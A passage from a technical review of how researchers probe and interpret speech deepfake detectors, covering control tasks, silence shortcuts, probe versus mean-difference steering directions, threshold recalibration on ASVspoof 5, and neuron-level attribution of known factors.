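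Testing on unseen attacks removes the need for a control task to rule out memorization of attacks. Hewitt and Liang's best possible control score depends on the share of test items whose type occurred in training, and that share is zero when every attack is new. The control labels for new attacks are random, so no probe can beat chance on them by remembering old attacks. A probe that still separates the new fakes from real speech must be using something that the new fakes share with the old ones or that the real recordings share with each other.

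Testing on new attacks protects against memorization only to the extent that the attacks differ from those in training. Two test attacks in ASVspoof 2019 reuse algorithms from the training set, and a probe that has memorized those algorithms' signatures will score well on them.

### Why a shortcut passes both tests

Layer R has the highest selectivity in the example and does best on unseen attacks, but it cannot detect synthesis. A long opening pause indicates real speech whichever system made the fakes, so a probe that relies on it also works on new attacks. Pause length doesn't help the probe learn the random split, because speech starts equally promptly in all the attacks, so control accuracy stays at chance. The shortcut therefore scores high on selectivity, which measures high accuracy with low capacity, because a probe needs hardly any capacity to learn "long pause means real".

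In real datasets, silence can be a shortcut for detecting synthetic speech. Müller and colleagues' silence-only network did far better than chance on a test set made up mostly of new attacks. Elabid and Arar could predict the length of the opening silence from every layer of WavLM Base, so a probe that uses this shortcut is using information already in the layers. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to separate the representation's contribution from the probe's, so the tasks cannot rule out a shortcut that the representation contains.

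The last row of the table exposes layer R, because a change to the recordings there removes the link between silence and the label. The same logic works for other cues. *VeriSpoof* (2026) reports tests of a detector built from a large audio language model. When the training data had no added processing, filtering out everything below 2 kHz made 11.6% to 26.8% of the fakes pass as genuine. Half a second of digital silence made 12.4% of the genuine ASVspoof 5 recordings look fake, and a 10-decibel boost with clipping did the same to 15.6%. The remedy was to apply the same processing to both classes in training, so that it no longer predicted the label. Telling the model which processing a recording had undergone brought no consistent further gain.

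Training or testing of this kind can only address cues that somebody has thought of. Controls with random labels do not require anyone to identify cues in advance, but they do not reveal shortcuts either.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang state in their abstract that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) tested this by running the random-tag task on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights. They compared ordinary probes with their own method, which has no separate classifier. It places a learned sequence of vectors in front of the text, and GPT-2 outputs the tag itself.

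| | Part-of-speech accuracy | Random-tag accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained GPT-2 | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Logistic regression, random weights | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |
| Prompting, trained GPT-2 | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Prompting, random weights | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. When random weights replaced the trained ones, it fell by 13 points for logistic regression and by 67 for prompting. Selectivity and accuracy on random weights also lead to contradictory conclusions about the probes. Prompting has lower selectivity than logistic regression on the trained network, which suggests that it does more of the learning itself. But on random weights it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it does little. Pretraining evidently makes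 words easier to tell apart, which helps with any task that depends on recognising words, including one with random labels.

The objection weakens the claim that control accuracy measures only the probe, but it affects Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers less. They read higher control accuracy on ELMo's first layer as a sign that word identity is easier to get there, which is a claim about the representation. For speech, ranking layers by selectivity would therefore penalise the layers that best distinguish attacks or speakers, even though such a layer may also be excellent at detecting fakes. Its low selectivity would show that a probe could have memorised the attacks, but not that it did.

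### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole idea of holding probes back. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) they treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *Y*:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

*H* is entropy, measured in bits. If half of the recordings are fake, *H(Y)* is one bit, and a representation that always distinguished real from fake would carry the full bit. On this view, probing for a property is the same as learning the task, and researchers should use the best probe available, since a weak one only underestimates the information.

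The data-processing inequality then has an awkward consequence. It says that computing something from a signal cannot add information about what the signal already depends on. A speech model computes layer 1 from the waveform *X*, layer 2 from layer 1, and so on, and therefore

$$I(X;Y) \ge I(h_1;Y) \ge I(h_2;Y) \ge \dots \ge I(h_{12};Y)$$

No layer can contain more information about whether a voice is fake than the waveform or any earlier layer does. If the network also gives different inputs different vectors, every layer contains as much of this information as the waveform. Yet when Mallat and colleagues put a linear probe on each layer of WavLM Base, the error generally fell with depth until layer 11. The curve therefore shows how easily a linear classifier can use the information in each layer, not how much information the layer contains. A different classifier could produce a different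 curve, as the conflicting layer rankings suggest.

The inequality holds between the full sequences of frame vectors, but most probes receive only a pooled vector, the average over time. The average of layer 10 does not determine the average of layer 11, because layer 11 exchanges information between frames before the averaging. A pooled late layer can therefore contain more information than a pooled early one, for instance about how sounds follow one another.

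Pimentel and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, another language model. In one task, BERT beat a control with one fixed vector per word in every language they analysed, but it held at most 12% more information than the control. This is a useful correction to claims about what language models have learned. For detecting fakes, however, the practical question is often how easily a classifier can extract the evidence. The waveform already contains that evidence, but engineers use a speech model because a small classifier with limited training data does better on the model's layers than on raw samples. Layer rankings are reasonable evidence of how easily a classifier can use each layer, but they are not an inventory of what each layer contains.

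Description-length probing turns ease of extraction into a number. Voita and Titov proposed it in 2020, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend it for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The idea is to count how many bits it takes to send somebody the labels if they already have the vectors. In one version the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of *t*<sub>1</sub> labels costs the full price. The sender and receiver then train a probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this to the end:

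$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

*K* is the number of classes, *S* the number of blocks, *x* the vectors, *y* the labels, and *p* with the subscript θ<sub>i</sub> the probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* examples. With two classes, a label takes one bit to encode when the probe assigns both classes equal probability, 0.01 bits when it assigns the correct class a probability of 99%, and 6.6 bits when it assigns the correct class only 1%. A layer's total is short if a probe learns the task from few examples and makes few confident mistakes. Two layers with the same final accuracy can have very different totals.

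Description length is no better than selectivity at detecting shortcuts. In the invented example, a probe on layer R would need only a few recordings to learn the rule about silence. If its probabilities were well calibrated, encoding each label would then take about 0.47 bits instead of one.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can find out what pretraining contributed by probing a copy of the model with random weights and measuring the trained network's gain over it at each layer. This control needs no word types or attack labels, so it applies unchanged to whole recordings.

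Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained and untrained versions of three speech models: a transformer and a recurrent network that transcribe speech, and a recurrent network that matches spoken captions to pictures. They probed for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, using either single frames or a summary of the whole utterance. In the recurrent networks, frame-level probes did nearly as well on untrained models as on trained ones, because even an untrained recurrent network mixes each frame with its neighbours, which makes phonemes easier to classify. With the utterance summary, the scores of trained and untrained networks diverged from the first recurrent layer on. In the transformer, both kinds of probe showed a clear benefit of training. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the frame-level probe, they would have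 concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent networks represent phonemes. They recommend always reporting the untrained baseline.

WavLM and XLS-R contain transformers, and spoofing probes mostly use summaries, so this experiment suggests that an untrained copy would do much worse. But spoofing detection is a different task, and silence, loudness and perhaps some vocoder traces may survive random filters well enough for a probe to use them. If an untrained WavLM Base matched the accuracy of a silence-only classifier, the probe's result on the trained model would be less impressive. An untrained network is therefore a better check on shortcuts than random labels, because it measures how well a probe can do with cues that any network would pass along. It still cannot show which cue the trained network relies on, and pretraining may sharpen a shortcut as well as a real trace of synthesis.

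Researchers working with text have faced the same problem of one label per item. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used random tags as a control for part-of-speech probes, but point out that control tasks of this type don't apply to whole sentences. For probes that assign a topic to a news article, they used an untrained recurrent network as the baseline. For Luganda, a language with little training data, some layers of the pretrained models did worse than this baseline.

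### Removing the property

None of these methods shows whether anything downstream uses the information that a probe finds. Amnesic probing tries to test that by erasing it. If *w* is the direction a linear probe has learned and *h* a vector from the layer, the erased vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which sets the score along *w* to zero and leaves every other direction alone. Since a property often lies along several directions, researchers fit a new probe to what is left and repeat the step until no linear probe succeeds. Then they measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

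Barez and colleagues list the ways erasure can mislead. It may leave some of the information behind or remove other information too. If behaviour does not change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. In spoof detection, erasing a probe's own direction ruins that probe by construction, so the test is informative only for a separately trained detector.

A drop in accuracy after erasure would show that the detector uses the erased direction, but that direction could encode a shortcut such as silence rather than synthesis. A more useful test would be to erase the suspected shortcut. Researchers could fit a probe for the length of the opening silence, remove what it finds from the layer, and check whether a new detector still works. This serves a similar purpose to trimming the audio and takes less work, but a nonlinear detector might recover what a linear erasure missed.

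### Which studies report such controls

In a large speech study, *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) probed four pretrained networks for the speaker's gender, the language, the Arabic dialect and the type of recording channel. As a control, they randomised the labels per recording, keeping the class proportions. They report selectivities of up to 84 points as evidence that their probes do not merely memorise.

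The figures don't support that much. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy. For language, with seven classes and a chance level of 14%, it was between 7% and 16%. Random labels should give roughly this result on new recordings, even for a probe with an enormous capacity to memorise. For gender, the control accuracy on the larger transformer was about 26%, far below the 50% or so that random labels should give in a two-class task. Chowdhury and colleagues may have scrambled only the training labels and scored the probe against the true ones. A probe that happened to favour the wrong labels would then score well below chance, which would inflate selectivity.

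They also compare against random features, which they describe in one place as random vectors and in another as random initialisation of the neurons' weights. For gender, this baseline reached 68% accuracy on the two convolutional networks, while always guessing the more common class would give 57%. Random vectors should not reach 68%, but an untrained network could, because its outputs would still carry some information about the speaker's pitch. If they used an untrained network, this is the more informative of their two controls.

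Spoof detection research has few such controls. Mallat and colleagues probe both layers and attention heads, but neither procedure includes random labels or an untrained copy of the model. In both, they train linear probes and test them on attacks that were not in the training set, which rules out memorised attack signatures as the explanation for the results. In the study of heads, they also chose and scored the heads on separate samples of recordings, which guards against picking a head that looked good by luck.

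Beheshti and colleagues' probing procedure has no such control either. They argue that decision trees avoid the capacity problem of neural classifiers, but they do not measure it, and a set of 200 trees is considerably more flexible than the logistic regression they rejected. Their five outside datasets protect the accuracy figures from memorisation, but the ranking of layers could still depend on the choice of probe, since some layers may benefit more than others from a classifier that can combine features nonlinearly. A control with random splits of the training attacks would show whether the trees memorise more easily from some layers than from others.

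Elabid and Arar's silence-only classifier and trimmed recordings test for the silence shortcut directly, which random labels cannot do. Omitting the untrained network is more serious than omitting random labels, because crediting pretraining with a layer's success requires showing that the same layer fails without pretraining. For a frozen model, that experiment takes only one more pass over the recordings with random weights and a second set of probes.

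## When an accurate probe points in a direction the detector does not use

Researchers can test whether a finished detector uses a probe's direction by shifting the detector's internal vectors along that direction and checking whether the verdict changes. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Lee, 2026), a one-person project report written after a course by the AI safety education organisation BlueDot Impact, applies this test to two detectors. In one of them, shifting the vectors along the direction of a probe with 98.8% accuracy had no effect on the verdict, but shifting them along the difference between the class averages reversed it.

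### Two detectors with the same back end

Both detectors use AASIST, the graph-based back end that El Kheir and colleagues also used. It has parallel spectral and temporal branches (*AASIST*, 2021). An extra summary node then collects information from the nodes that the network scores highest (*SpAArSIST*, 2026). The result is an embedding, a vector of 160 numbers, which a linear output layer turns into a probability that the recording is real.

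The smaller detector, AASIST, has 297,866 parameters and starts from 70 fixed frequency filters. SSL-AASIST has 318 million parameters and starts from XLS-R. Both were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, but only SSL-AASIST was also trained on artificially distorted audio. Its XLS-R component was fine-tuned on real-or-fake labels, so Lee's results don't show what pretraining alone produces.

### Moving a recording along a direction

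Lee took activations from three places in each detector: the spectral branch, the temporal branch and the embedding. At each place the difference of class means is

$$d = \mu_{\text{fake}} - \mu_{\text{real}}$$

where the two μ are the average activations of fake and real recordings. Computing *d* needs no training.

A sufficiency test adds *d* to the activations of a real recording. If the detector then classifies the recording as fake, the shift along *d* was enough to change its output. In AASIST's spectral branch, this lowered the probability of "real" from 0.997 to 0.015. A necessity test subtracts *d* from the activations of a fake to see whether the detector still classifies it as fake. The probability of "real" rose from 0.107 to 0.885. A random vector of the same length hardly changed the probability in either test.

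The term "necessity" slightly overstates what this test shows. Subtracting *d* removes evidence that a recording is fake, but it can also move the recording's representation past the midpoint and add evidence that it is real. Setting the component along *d* to a neutral value would test the effect of removal alone.

Lee then trained a logistic regression probe on the same activations. Its AUROC was 0.9993. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random recording of one class above a random recording of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) Lee moved real recordings along the probe's weight vector *w* and compared the outcome with the other two directions:

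| Real recordings moved along | Probability of "real" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.997 |
| Difference of class means | 0.033 |
| Probe direction | 0.997 |
| Random direction | 0.999 |

All three pushes had a strength of 3. Lee does not explain the unit, or why the push along the mean difference gives 0.033 here and 0.015 in the sufficiency test, though both figures show a clear reversal.

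### Why the two directions differ

A probe's direction maximises the gap between the classes relative to the spread within each class. Under certain conditions this has an exact form:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Σ is the within-class covariance, which records how much each number varies among recordings of the same class and which numbers vary together. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this direction if it has unlimited data and both classes have the same covariance. Neither condition holds exactly in a real detector, and Lee treats the formula as approximate.

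A two-dimensional example shows what the inverse covariance does. It comes from brain research, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading classifier weights as a map of brain activity. Two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2. Within each class, channel 1 has a variance of 1.02, channel 2 a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier is then

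$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix}0.15 & 0.30\\ 0.30 & 1.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}7.1\\ 14.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The probe gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, although channel 2 contains no information about the class. Channel 2 does contain information about the noise in channel 1, so adding it cancels some of that noise and raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 with channel 1 alone to 0.92.

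Now suppose a detector labels a recording fake whenever channel 1 is above zero and ignores channel 2. The average real recording has a channel 1 value of −1.5. A push of length 3 along the mean difference raises it to +1.5, which changes the label to fake. A push of the same length along the classifier's direction raises channel 1 by only 1.34, to −0.16, so the label stays real. That push also moves channel 2 by 2.68, which has no effect on the label. A push along the classifier's direction must be 2.2 times as long as one along the mean difference to change the label.

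The example also shows that a spoofing probe's largest weights may not identify the features of synthetic speech. Some may be on features that track background noise and are the same in real and fake recordings. Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, which turns them into a pattern of class differences. In the example, this gives a vector proportional to (1, 0), which is the correct pattern.

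### How often the probe direction failed

Lee repeated the test in both detectors. The table gives the strength at which each direction reversed the verdict, so lower numbers mean a more effective direction.

| Detector and place | Test | Mean difference | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, spectral branch | Sufficiency | 2.12 | never | never |
| AASIST, temporal branch | Sufficiency | 1.05 | 2.66 | never |
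| AASIST, embedding | Sufficiency | 0.68 | 1.31 | never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Sufficiency | 1.26 | 2.29 | never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Necessity | 0.80 | never | never |
| SSL-AASIST, spectral branch | Not stated | never | never | never |
| SSL-AASIST, embedding | Two tests | 0.66 / 0.33 | 1.58 / 1.23 | 2.26 / 1.70 |

Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. Lee concludes that the probe direction had no effect in two of six valid cells and that the mean difference was stronger in all six. The table shows only five cells in which the mean difference reverses the verdict and the random direction does not, so the count of six is hard to reconstruct. With either count, there is much better evidence that the probe direction usually works but needs a push about twice as long as the mean difference does than that it has no effect.

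The last row shows why the experiment needs a random direction as a control. In SSL-AASIST's embedding, pushing along the probe direction reverses the verdict, but so does pushing along a random direction, so Lee discards the cell. The mean difference needed less than a third of the random direction's strength there, so the control weakens the evidence for the probe direction much more than the evidence for the mean difference. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used the same control in a language model and found that steering along a logistic probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions.

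Even the two inert cells might respond to a stronger push along the probe direction. In AASIST's spectral branch, the cosine between the probe direction *w* and the mean difference *d* was 0.391, where 1 means the same direction. Lee points out that random pairs average about 0.09, and concludes that a cosine test would have wrongly validated the probe. But a cosine of 0.391 means that only 39% of a push along *w* goes along *d*. If the strengths measure equal distances, a push of 3 along *w* moves a recording by about 1.2 along *d*, while a push along *d* must reach 2.12 to reverse the verdict. The probe would then need a strength of about 5.4, and Lee reports no strength above 3.

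That explains why the verdict didn't change, but not why the probability didn't. If the detector's log-odds fell in proportion to the distance along *d*, the probability of "real" should have dropped to about 0.9, but it stayed at 0.997. Either the response is far from proportional, which is plausible in a graph attention network, or the rest of the probe's direction counteracts the part that affects the detector. Testing strengths up to about 6 would help distinguish a weak direction from one with no effect.

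### The same result in language models

Lee credits Marks and Tegmark with the weaker general result. They had language models label statements as true or false, such as claims about what a Spanish word means, and shifted the models' internal vectors along directions from several kinds of probe. A score of 0 meant the shift had no effect, and 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic direction scored 0.13 in LLaMA-2-13B and the mean-difference direction scored 0.77. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. In the reverse test, making that model call true statements false, the logistic direction did better, at 0.99 against 0.89.

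Part of the gap in the smaller model could come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. In the two-dimensional example, the push has length 1.34 along the classifier's direction and 3 along the mean difference, and the first moves channel 1 only a fifth as far.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with this by comparing directions at equal side effects, meaning that each push changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They also tested directions between the two extremes:

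$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

With a small λ, this direction is close to the probe, and with a very large λ it becomes the mean difference. In three language models, the best λ for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best λ for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the answers. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, so how much steering effect is lost by using a probe direction depends on the concept. The mean difference was a worse detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probe.

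The setting λ resembles the penalty that researchers use to keep a probe's weights small, and a missing penalty is one possible reason for a completely inert probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a continuous quantity. If the probe's inputs are uncorrelated directions, each gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and *n* the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight for a tiny chance covariance. Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. Moving the model along the unpenalised direction did no more than leaving it alone, while a well-chosen penalty about halved the error of the intervention. Their theory does not cover logistic probes, and Lee does not report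 a penalty, so this remains a guess about the audio detectors. Refitting the probe at several penalties would test it cheaply.

The two directions are sometimes similar. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for two traits in two language models and found average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in the fourth. Its explanation is that the logistic direction rotates away when the classes overlap. This does not fit Lee's case well, because the AASIST probe separated its classes almost perfectly and still had a cosine of 0.391. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both directions, tracing a model's computation with the mean difference and applying the covariance correction only to measure accuracy.

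### Lost information or a misplaced threshold

Probes are more reliable for testing whether information has survived up to a certain point in a detector. Lee used them this way to find out why both detectors fail on ASVspoof 5 after training on ASVspoof 2019. At the default threshold of 0.5, AASIST rejected 70.2% of the real recordings and SSL-AASIST rejected 57.6%, so the two failures look alike from the outputs alone.

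Three things could have gone wrong. The embedding may no longer separate the classes, which would require retraining the network. The embedding may still separate them while the output layer weights its 160 numbers badly, which can be fixed by refitting 161 parameters. Or the scores may still rank the recordings well, and only the threshold may be wrong. Lee probed the embedding and then tried the two repairs that don't require retraining the network, fitting them on one part of the ASVspoof 5 sample and testing on another.

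| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| EER on ASVspoof 5 | 29.6% | 4.2% |
| AUROC of a probe on the embedding | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Error as released | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Error after moving the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Error after refitting the output layer | 23.0% | 3.0% |

SSL-AASIST's embedding still separates real from fake almost perfectly, and a new threshold removes 85% of its errors. The new threshold is a probability of about 0.0003, so the detector was scoring most real and fake recordings near zero but ranking them in nearly the right order. AASIST's embedding has lost part of the evidence, and its error is still 23% after both repairs. The error counts imply a sample of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake recordings, so SSL-AASIST's last improvement, from 4.2% to 3.0%, amounts to at most 24 recordings.

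A probe on AASIST's spectral branch had an AUROC of 0.881, higher than a probe on the embedding. But the output layer does not receive the spectral branch directly. A researcher who probed only that branch would have expected a refit to remove 48% of the errors, but it removed 39%. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not always the right one to probe for estimating what a particular repair can achieve.

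Lee warns that SSL-AASIST's good ranking may be partly due to XLS-R's pretraining data, which include the corpus behind ASVspoof 5's real speech, and names In-the-Wild as the better test. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, had already run SSL-AASIST on In-the-Wild, using the threshold that gave equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019. It rejected 78.7% of the real speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. The EER was 11.2%, so the threshold was again the larger problem, but the ranking was worse than in Lee's sample.

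Zhou and Wang also prove that the EER stays the same under any score adjustment that keeps the recordings in the same order, such as adding a constant to every score.

Lee chose the new threshold using labelled recordings from the new source, which the operator of a detector may not have. Zhou and Wang tried to avoid the need for labels by treating the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake. This lowered the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%. But on a set of deepfakes from ASVspoof 2021, where 96% of the recordings are fake, the corrected detector accepted every recording as real.

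### Which findings carried over

Lee asked the same nine questions about both detectors. Three answers were the same for both, three reversed, one held only under some conditions, and two questions did not apply to one of the detectors. Of the six questions that do not concern deliberate attacks, two had the same answer for both. Each detector has a single direction that controls its verdict, and each detector's confidence predicts its errors well on familiar data.

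The reason for failure on ASVspoof 5 is one of the reversals, and the relative effect of the two branches is another. Lee replaced a branch's activations with those of a recording from the other class, measured the change in the verdict, and subtracted the change caused by random numbers with the same mean and spread. In AASIST the spectral and temporal branches had nearly equal effects, 0.312 and 0.306. In SSL-AASIST the spectral branch's effect was 0.008 and the temporal branch's was 0.250. The subtraction matters because random numbers alone produced 0.645 of the temporal branch's original 0.895 effect in SSL-AASIST.

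The remaining reversal is the most secure, since it requires neither a probe nor an intervention. The output layer is linear, so the gap between the average scores of real and fake recordings splits exactly into contributions from the parts of the embedding:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{j=1}^{160} v_j\,(\mu_{\text{real},j} - \mu_{\text{fake},j})$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the output layer's weight on the *j*-th number. Some of the 160 numbers are maxima over the nodes of a graph, some are averages, and some come from the summary node. The maxima supply 8% of the gap in AASIST and 62% in SSL-AASIST. The summary node supplies 29% in AASIST and 6.8% in SSL-AASIST. Lee writes that the summary node's large share in AASIST would have looked like an insight into the architecture if only AASIST had been analyzed.

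In AASIST, each spectral node corresponds to a frequency band, and no single band had much effect. In SSL-AASIST, the corresponding numbers are abstract combinations of XLS-R's output rather than frequency bands, so the question of which frequencies carry the evidence no longer applies.

Lee says that three out of nine is not an estimate of how often such findings carry over. The comparison involves one published copy of each detector, and several of the SSL-AASIST results come from a single random seed. The detectors differ in both training audio and front end, so the reversals can't be attributed to XLS-R. It is also unclear whether a second AASIST, trained from a different starting point, would give the same results as the first, since Xiao and Vu's layer weights changed between training runs of an otherwise identical detector.

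## How much of the decision known factors explain at the level of neurons

Shifting a detector's internal vectors shows which direction controls the verdict, but not what that direction represents. It may represent traces of synthesis, or it may represent silence, compression or the speaker's gender. Evidence Subspace Projection, a method from July 2026, describes real and fake speech by which neurons are active, takes the difference between the two, and calculates how much of that difference lies along the variation that each known factor produces. The method was applied to XLS-R and HuBERT, both frozen and after training on fakes.

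### Counting active neurons for each speech sound

The method for counting active neurons comes from Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), who studied MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT, in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*. Each of the model's feed-forward blocks has 3,072 neurons. Their activity is almost never exactly zero, so there is no natural cutoff between active and inactive neurons. They therefore ranked the neurons in every frame by the size of their activity and counted the top 1%, about 31 neurons, as active.

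The recordings have a label for the speech sound in each frame, so it is possible to calculate how often a neuron is active during a given sound, such as the vowel "ah". A neuron with no preference would be active in 1% of those frames. The neurons that are active more often than that form the sound's activation pattern. The patterns can also be split by the speaker's sex. A neuron counts as female if it is active for at least 80% of the sounds when women speak them but for fewer than 80% when men do.

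To test whether such neurons matter, Lin and colleagues took a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to identify speakers and removed the neurons' contribution to the frame. Removing the male neurons raised identification error by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. Removing the female neurons raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. The contrast is a control, because general damage to the network would have raised the error about equally for both groups. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) extends the approach from gender to clusters of similar speakers.

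Counting per sound is useful for detecting spoofing because real and fake recordings may contain different words, and a difference in vocabulary could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in authenticity. However, the counts ignore how active a neuron is, so a vocoder that made a thousand neurons slightly more active without lifting any into the top 1% would not change the pattern.

### From activation patterns to a share

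Evidence Subspace Projection summarises each group of recordings in a vector of such activation patterns, covering all layers of the model. Subtracting the vector for spoofed speech from the one for real speech gives the direction Δ:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{spoof}}$$

A factor such as gender, codec or attack type has several categories, and each category gets its own vector in the same way. Together these vectors define a subspace, which is a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. Projecting Δ onto the subspace of factor *F* keeps the part of Δ that lies within it, and the share explained is

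$$E_F = \frac{\lVert P_F\,\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

where *P<sub>F</sub>* is the projection. The share is 0 if the subspace is at right angles to Δ and 1 if it contains Δ completely.

An invented example with three neurons shows the calculation. The numbers are the percentages of frames in which each neuron is active.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 5 | 3 | 6 |
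| Spoofed speech | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Δ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The squared length of Δ is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If silence affects only neuron 1, its subspace is a line, the projection of Δ onto it is (2, 0, 0), and silence explains 4/9, or 44%, of the squared length. If codecs affect neurons 2 and 3 in various proportions, their subspace is a plane, the projection is (0, 1, 2), and codecs explain 5/9, or 56%.

Codecs explain a larger share of Δ than silence does, but they span a plane, while silence spans only a line. In three dimensions, a random line explains a third of Δ on average, and a random plane explains two thirds. Silence therefore explains more than the average for a random line, while codecs explain less than the average for a random plane.

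To correct for this, the developers divide each share by the factor's effective rank, a measure from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*. It counts dimensions according to how much they are used. The singular values σ<sub>k</sub> of a matrix, here the one that holds the category vectors, measure how far it extends along each of its directions, and

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

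If the codec vectors extend equally far in both directions of their plane, both values of *p* are ½ and the effective rank is 2. If they extend three times as far in one direction as in the other, the effective rank is 1.75. Dividing the codec score by the effective rank gives 28% in the first case and 32% in the second. Silence has a single direction, so its effective rank is 1 and its score stays at 44%.

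The division can also make a strong factor look weak. If a factor had eight equally strong directions and one of them accounted for 40% of Δ, its score would be only 5%. The scores therefore measure how well each factor lines up with Δ per dimension, not how much of Δ it explains in total.

### What frozen models pick up

On the ASVspoof 2019 test set, silence explained 13% to 14% of Δ per effective rank in the frozen models. For a single direction, 13% would correspond to a cosine of 0.36 between silence and the real-fake difference. On In-the-Wild, silence explained 0.3% to 0.5%, which agrees with the results of the silence-only classifiers. The square in the formula discards the sign, so the percentage would still have been high if fakes in In-the-Wild had reliably longer pauses.

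Gender scored 1.4% or less. That is reassuring, since a detector should not treat men's voices as more or less genuine than women's.

Attack type scored much higher on ASVspoof 5, at 19.2% for XLS-R and 29.6% for HuBERT. Attack type varies only among fakes, so in an ideal detector's representation it would be at right angles to Δ, and all fakes would lie equally far from real speech. Alignment with Δ means that some attacks lie closer to real speech than others, and a detector will tend to miss those. Since a total share cannot exceed 100%, a score of 29.6% also implies an effective rank of at most 3.4, so HuBERT's differences between attack types must be concentrated in a few directions.

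A frozen model makes no decision, though. Δ is calculated from each dataset's own labels, so a low silence score on In-the-Wild means that silence doesn't separate real from synthetic voices in that dataset. The score would be only indirect evidence that a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was wrongly applying what it had learned about pauses to those recordings.

### What fine-tuning changes

The developers then fine-tuned both models, once on ASVspoof 2019 and once on ASVspoof 5, and measured the EERs on four ASVspoof test sets:

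| Test set | XLS-R, trained on 2019 | HuBERT, trained on 2019 | XLS-R, trained on 5 | HuBERT, trained on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.25% | 0.53% | 15.75% | 16.69% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 5.37% | 7.66% | 19.33% | 20.16% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 3.81% | 5.91% | 10.86% | 16.10% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 17.98% | 22.47% | 5.69% | 10.05% |

Fine-tuning on either dataset lowered the scores for vocoder and attack type. The largest drop was about 18 percentage points, for HuBERT on ASVspoof 5, where the frozen model had scored highest. Training on real-or-fake labels should have this effect, because every attack gets the same label and the network benefits from treating all fakes alike.

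By contrast, training on ASVspoof 2019 raised the scores for signal properties (codec, transmission, silence and two spectral factors) more than training on ASVspoof 5 did, and the score for silence rose most. The developers attribute this to the older dataset's uniform recording conditions, which can link a property like pause length to the label. The varied recordings of ASVspoof 5 remove most of these links.

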